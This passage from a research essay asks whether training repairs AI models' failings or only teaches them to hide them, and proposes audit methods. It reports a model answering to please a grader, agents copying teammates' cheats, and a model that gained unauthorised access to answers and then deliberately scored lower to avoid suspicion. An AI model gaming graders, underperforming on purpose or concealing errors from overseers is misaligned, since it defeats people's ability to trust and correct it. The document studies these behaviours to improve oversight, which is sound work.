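The late version already broke the promise in nearly 87% of cases before it read any documents, so the change came mainly from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model behave much better. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour on neutral choices of coding style also tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

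*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, gives an example from a late version of o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

The researchers checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. This training raised the gap from 33 to 86 points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The gap grew much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

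These results make it more plausible that training can produce good behaviour that depends on the grader. But they don't show that the released o3 behaved this way, because it had further training. They come from a single training run, and the increase varied between evaluations. They also measure whom the model follows, not whether it hides its errors, and a model that seeks a careful grader's approval may do excellent work as long as it believes the grader is checking.

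Safety training should in principle reduce a model's tendency to reason about what graders reward, but it might only teach the model what they reward in a few more situations. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant says the biggest question is how much of this reasoning is undone and how much is merely masked, and answers that it is "definitely not completely undone".

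### What each reading predicts

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* observes that visible misbehaviour is falling in leading models and asks whether the models are becoming aligned. If the failings are being repaired, cheating should become rarer even where nothing suggests a test, and the improvement should extend to harder work. Careful audits of apparently honest runs should find fewer missed cases than before, and the models' reports should match what they did. If models are mainly hiding their failings better, the fall should be largest in tests that models can recognise and for the kinds of cheating that graders detect most easily, and careful audits should find at least as many missed cases as before.

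Greenblatt's forecast that easily noticed failings will improve first is consistent with failings being either repaired or better hidden. So would be a rise in the proportion of cheats that are subtle, because removing obvious cheats raises that proportion even if subtle ones become no more common. The number of subtle cheats per 100 runs on the same tasks would better distinguish the two explanations, but none of these tests reports it over time.

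The low scores on Gray Swan's private scenarios are the best evidence that failings are repaired. Fable 5.2's false descriptions and its response to the extra line fit better with failings being hidden. Both could be true of the same model if it cheats less often overall but its remaining cheating is harder to recognise.

Task difficulty helps explain this mixture. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman's test of agents that use tools, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. This suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, the models would have improved on easier tasks, but their low cheating rates there would not predict how they handle work at the limit of their ability, which is the kind Greenblatt gives them. Thaman also found that simple changes that made the environment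 harder to exploit removed about 88% of the cheating without lowering success on the tasks. A falling cheating rate may therefore reflect better-designed tests, unless the tests stay the same.

Whether a model cheats also depends on what its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A model that had lost the tendency to cheat should not have regained it so easily, though these agents were not necessarily hiding anything.

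In at least one reported case, a model seems to have deliberately avoided suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A test that flagged only implausibly high scores would have missed this. Anthropic did discover it, but we can't infer from one case how often others go unnoticed.

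Using a model can reveal some failings that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company's staff used before a wider release. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured, and the company paused access. It then built new tests from these failures, trained the model further, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. This process can repair the failings that staff notice, but the new tests do not cover those they overlook.

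## Tests that separate repair from concealment

To find failures that people overlook, researchers need to compare a model's outputs from before and after training, using a source of truth that played no part in the training.

### What to measure

A basic comparison has four steps:

1. Choose prompts that the training did not use, and generate outputs from both versions with the same settings.
2. Mix the outputs, remove anything that identifies the version, and have raters judge them under their usual conditions.
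3. Get a gold label for every output, including those that the raters approved, from a source that training never used.
4. Calculate the error rate, the catch rate, the number of uncaught errors per 100 outputs, and task coverage, which is the share of the requested content that the outputs supply.

A missing part counts against coverage, not as an error. Researchers should also record whether the output admitted the gap.

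The invented figures below show four ways approval could rise from 76% to 85.6%. The last column gives the catch rate when raters see the output without its supporting argument, such as an explanation or code comments.

| | Error rate | Catch rate | Uncaught errors per 100 | Task coverage | Catch rate without the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 60% | 16 | 90% | 60% |
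| Repair | 24% | 60% | 9.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Omission | 24% | 60% | 9.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Masking | 40% | 36% | 25.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Persuasion | 40% | 36% | 25.6 | 90% | 60% |

Repair and omission differ here only in coverage, and masking and persuasion differ only in the last column. Real training can mix all four. For example, if the error rate fell to 20% and the catch rate to 40%, uncaught errors would drop to 12 per 100 even if the remaining errors had become harder to spot.

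Comparing catch rates requires large samples because only wrong outputs count. When the catch rate is near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions is about 14 percentage points with 100 wrong outputs from each, and about 7 with 400.

A single training run can also mislead. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times on an arithmetic game. The model had already learned to report its failures, and the reward depended only on whether it solved the problem. It ended up solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. That share finished above its starting level in ten runs and below it in the other ten. Someone who had trained the model once could have concluded that the reward made it much more open or much less so, although the average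 barely changed. (Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread.)

The hidden tests that supply the gold label need checking too. Before relying on them, Gozel ran them on 16 deliberately broken programs, and they caught 15. They missed one that reordered the user's original list, because the list in the relevant check was already in order. Every program that Gozel ran passed that check, so it inflated the scores of faulty programs. In one run, average correctness on the interval task would have been 0.52 without the check, instead of 0.68.

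### Errors of equal difficulty

Because repair can lower the catch rate by removing the obvious errors first, researchers need to compare errors of equal difficulty. One way is to sort errors into types and calculate

$$c_{\text{adj}} = \sum_k w_k c_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of errors that were of type $k$ before training and $c_k$ is the catch rate for that type afterwards. In the earlier example with 30 obvious and 10 subtle errors, repair alone lowered the catch rate from 60% to 45%, although raters still caught 75% of the obvious errors and 15% of the subtle ones. With the original mix, the adjusted rate is $0.75 \times 75\% + 0.25 \times 15\% = 60\%$, so the errors had not become harder to spot.

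For real outputs, error types must describe what is wrong, such as a false date or an unhandled input, rather than how noticeable it is. Otherwise, a masked error would move from the obvious group to the subtle one, and the adjusted rate would not reflect the change. In video, matching the motion in pairs of clips similarly keeps difficulty equal.

### Planted errors

Researchers can control difficulty more tightly by planting the errors themselves. They could take correct answers from a model before and after training, change one date in each, and have raters check them. If raters catch fewer of the false dates in the trained model's answers, the way it writes makes errors harder to see. Differences in the mistakes each version makes on its own can't explain the result, because both sets contain the same kind of error.

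In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors on a large scale at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that a model reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

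The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than a comparison set of ChatGPT's own bugs. But that set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught, so we can learn little from it about natural bugs that nobody notices. Planted errors can also differ from natural ones in ways that affect a detector's performance, as Wen and colleagues' failed probe illustrates.

Researchers can also plant errors in the help that raters receive. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people wrote critiques of video captions. Language models then made good critiques inaccurate, incomplete or unconstructive, introducing one fault at a time to isolate its effect. The same approach could work on videos, for example by distorting one hand in an otherwise sound clip.

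### More time and better evidence

If errors are present but hard to see, raters should catch more of them when given more time or access to sources. Researchers can randomly assign some raters to get this help and have raters with and without it judge outputs from both the original and the trained model. If the help raises the catch rate by 10 points for the original model and 30 points for the trained one, a larger share of the trained model's errors had gone unnoticed because raters lacked time or information.

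*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested people and an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people judged 71.3% correctly and the fact-checker 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

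Accuracy rose further to 91.3% when raters could see the search results and quotations the fact-checker found, but not its reasoning or verdict. If the fact-checker's verdicts on the other sentences stayed the same, raters must have judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly. Showing raters the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice, and help that steered them more strongly began to do harm. A developer therefore can't measure the value of such help once and assume it will last.

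### Asking for what the model avoids

The easiest way to test for omission is to request the missing content directly. Suppose that 60% of a video model's fast clips have a visible flaw, compared with 20% of its slow ones. If training reduces fast clips from half of the total to a tenth, the share of clips with a flaw drops from 40% to 24%, even though the model hasn't improved at either kind. Requesting only fast motion from the model before and after training would reveal this, because 60% of the clips would have a flaw both times. A drop to 30% would show that the model had learned to draw fast motion better.

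The same test works for a vague date or a blurred background. Researchers first need to check that the model complied, because a clip that stays slow when the prompt specifies fast motion is itself a failure of coverage. The table gives one check for each medium.

| Medium | Check |
|---|---|
| Text | Require exact dates and figures, and verify each one in an original source |
| Code | Run the program on new inputs, then remove a value it needs and see whether it reports the problem |
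| Images | Require sharp focus throughout, and count malformed details at full size |
| Video | Require a particular fast movement, measure how much movement occurs, and count the flaws in every frame |
| Speech | Require stress on a particular word, and ask listeners who don't know the request which word was stressed |

For text, claim-level F1 can then show whether the exact answers made the model less accurate. The image and speech checks are proposals, and the experiments on image and speech rewards described earlier did not include them.

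### Critiques written by models

Some methods are meant to change the incentive to hide errors as well as measure the result. The most direct is to help raters find errors. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that another person had written to be misleading.

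Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But they found no clear sign that the models' ability to name a flaw was catching up with their ability to tell that a summary had one. A model may therefore be able to detect some flaws that it never reports to the rater.

McAleese and colleagues extended the approach to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to write critiques. It caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

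CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so in only 6% of cases. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The result is still direct evidence that raters had approved serious errors in real training data.

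McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs fairly often, though contractors working with it made fewer such mistakes than it made alone. These false alarms can reduce the reward for repair, which is the catch rate minus the share of correct outputs that raters reject. If critiques raise the catch rate from 40% to 60% but also raise the share of correct outputs rejected from 0% to 20%, the reward for repair stays at 40 points. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with the help of critiques, so they didn't test whether it would hide fewer errors.

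Later work has tried to make critiques more reliable, for example by rewarding a critic when its comments lead another model to correct its answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that this reward alone makes critiques more helpful but does little to teach the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that training can collapse. It proposes training the critic to do both. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weak model to criticise a stronger one and keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful. Without the relevance check, a vague comment could get credit for a correction that the stronger model would have made anyway. This method needs a way to check the revised answer, and there often isn't one where hidden errors matter most.

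### Answers that are easier to check

Instead of helping the rater, developers can train a model to write answers that a weaker rater can check. Kirchner and colleagues set this as the goal of their game between a model and a smaller judge. Ideally, the helpful model always gives correct solutions that the judge accepts. If $v(x,z)$ is the judge's verdict on solution $z$ to problem $x$, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the judge should also satisfy

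$$v(x,z) = 0$$

for every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could produce. The "sneaky" role supplies wrong solutions that come close to breaking this rule, so that the judge can learn from them.

After several rounds, the helpful solutions were about as easy for people to judge as those from the original model, and more of them were correct. The model still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest a second model could avoid some of this gap by turning the first model's rough reasoning into a clear solution.

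The method worked when the judge had a thousandth of the model's training compute. Training became unstable when the judge had a ten-thousandth, and people found the solutions hard to follow when the judge was as large as the model. Kirchner and colleagues tested the judges by training new models solely to fool them. From the second round on, none of these models beat a judge with a hundredth of the compute within 8,000 training steps, though some beat smaller judges until the fifth round.

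The main weakness is that training requires problems with known answers, and a developer can already reject wrong solutions to those. The method would be more valuable if the habit of writing clearly carried over to problems without an answer key, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test this.

### Ratings after the consequences

A rater can also judge advice better after seeing where it leads. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, delayed ratings produced a more honest chatbot. Their explanation compares two ways to value its advice $y$:

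$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here $s$ is the real situation, including what each product can do, and $U(s)$ is the shopper's expected benefit from what they do next. An immediate rating depends on $b$, the shopper's belief after hearing the advice. A delayed rating uses $P$, the belief of a simulator that has not seen the conversation. A false claim about a television can make $b$ more favorable but can't change $P$, so it can't raise the delayed rating by creating false hope. An inaccurate simulator still gives some wrong ratings, but what the chatbot says can't cause those mistakes.

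Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice. The shopping training also carried over to other tests. On a set of hallucination tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training on delayed ones. In the human study, people's first impressions were significantly correlated with how much they benefited for the chatbot trained on delayed ratings, but not for the other chatbot.

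Delayed ratings work only if the consequences become visible. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything learned no more about the products, so they couldn't penalise a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. A subtle fault in a bridge design or a medical plan might take years to appear, and a simulator could reveal it sooner only if it modelled that kind of fault.

### Rewarding admissions of fault

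A model that gains by hiding a failure in its answer might still report it elsewhere if the report is rewarded separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes 2025 work on "confessions" by Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI. After each main answer, the model wrote a separate confession and was rewarded for its honesty there regardless of how well it did the task, so admitting a fault did not reduce its task reward. The method reportedly missed little of the misbehaviour it was meant to detect.

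A confession discloses an error but doesn't repair it, and the original reward can still favour hiding the error in the main answer. The confession's grader also needs to know whether it is true, because a false denial of a fault the grader misses earns as much as an honest denial. The method is most useful if models that learn to admit detectable faults also admit faults the grader can't detect. A related method provides some evidence that they do. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained with that method to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more willing to reveal hidden objectives.

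*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small add-on to the model and switches it off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't change that answer. The confessions method instead uses the same weights for the answer and the honest report, so training for honesty could in principle affect performance on the task.

Feng and colleagues also tested ways to preserve admissions during training that rewards only correct answers. In programming tasks, rewarding admissions made them more common or brought them back, but only while the model still produced some.

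They instead penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, but only on failed answers in the right format. This roughly halved the standard deviation of admissions between runs of the small Qwen model, from 0.189 to 0.089, but lowered accuracy somewhat. In a larger version with 7 billion parameters, false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, and failures it didn't mention fell from 21% to 2%. The larger model also solved slightly more problems. This method preserves a habit the model already has, so it can't make a model honest if it wasn't honest before.

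### Judging related answers together

A wrong answer may look plausible alone but clash with other answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose scoring how well a whole set of answers fits together. If $P(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the whole set, their measure is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(a_1, \dots, a_n)}{P(a_1) \cdots P(a_n)}.$$

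Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.2. If they support each other and have a joint probability of 0.1, the score is about 1.3. If they conflict and have a joint probability of 0.01, the score is −2, although neither answer looks suspicious by itself.

Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related mathematics problems, once honestly and once with instructions to be "incorrect but convincing". They scored the solutions using a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The deceptive solutions did better than the honest ones when the model scored each solution separately, but worse when it scored each group together, even though the problems were far beyond its ability. If the result holds up, a weak rater could detect errors it can't understand.

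However, the one-at-a-time score was easy to beat because it was only the probability that the small model gave to each solution's text, rather than a verdict from a judge asked to find mistakes. Every group was entirely honest or entirely deceptive, and GPT-5 produced the errors on request. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method can find one wrong answer among several correct ones or an error that arose in ordinary training.

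Answers can also agree because they share a mistake. In Gozel's interval task, for example, the writer and the judge misunderstood the rule in the same way, so a set of solutions based on that misunderstanding could be entirely consistent. Qiu and colleagues argue that making many related answers plausible together amounts to telling the truth, and that a scoring model's broad knowledge makes consistent falsehoods unlikely, but this is too optimistic for errors that the scoring model shares.

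Joint scoring also improved a model's answers without an answer key. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on problems outside the set. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, but choosing that round requires knowing the correct answers. After many rounds, some text became unnatural while still scoring well on automatic tests, which suggests that models can over-optimise the joint score too.

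### Checks held back from training

Any check that developers use for training becomes another rater, and the model can learn to exploit whatever the check misses. This applies to critiques, confession graders and joint scores as much as to the original ratings. Developers therefore need some checks that never affect the reward.

The held-back check should also use a different kind of evidence. A second model judge may share the first one's blind spots, as several of Zhou's judges did. Checking a claim against an original document, running a program or waiting for a real outcome is less likely to repeat a judge's mistakes.

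A check that is kept out of the reward can still mislead developers if they use it to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have an error rate of 40%, and a developer audits 100 outputs from each. By chance, the version with the best result will appear to have an error rate of about 31%. Auditing a fresh set of outputs from the chosen version would remove this bias.

Developers can use separate checks for training, for choosing a version and for a final audit. If the final audit finds a problem and they train the model to fix it, they need new cases for the next audit. They can still use the old cases to check whether the known problem has returned, but a good score on them is no longer independent evidence of repair.
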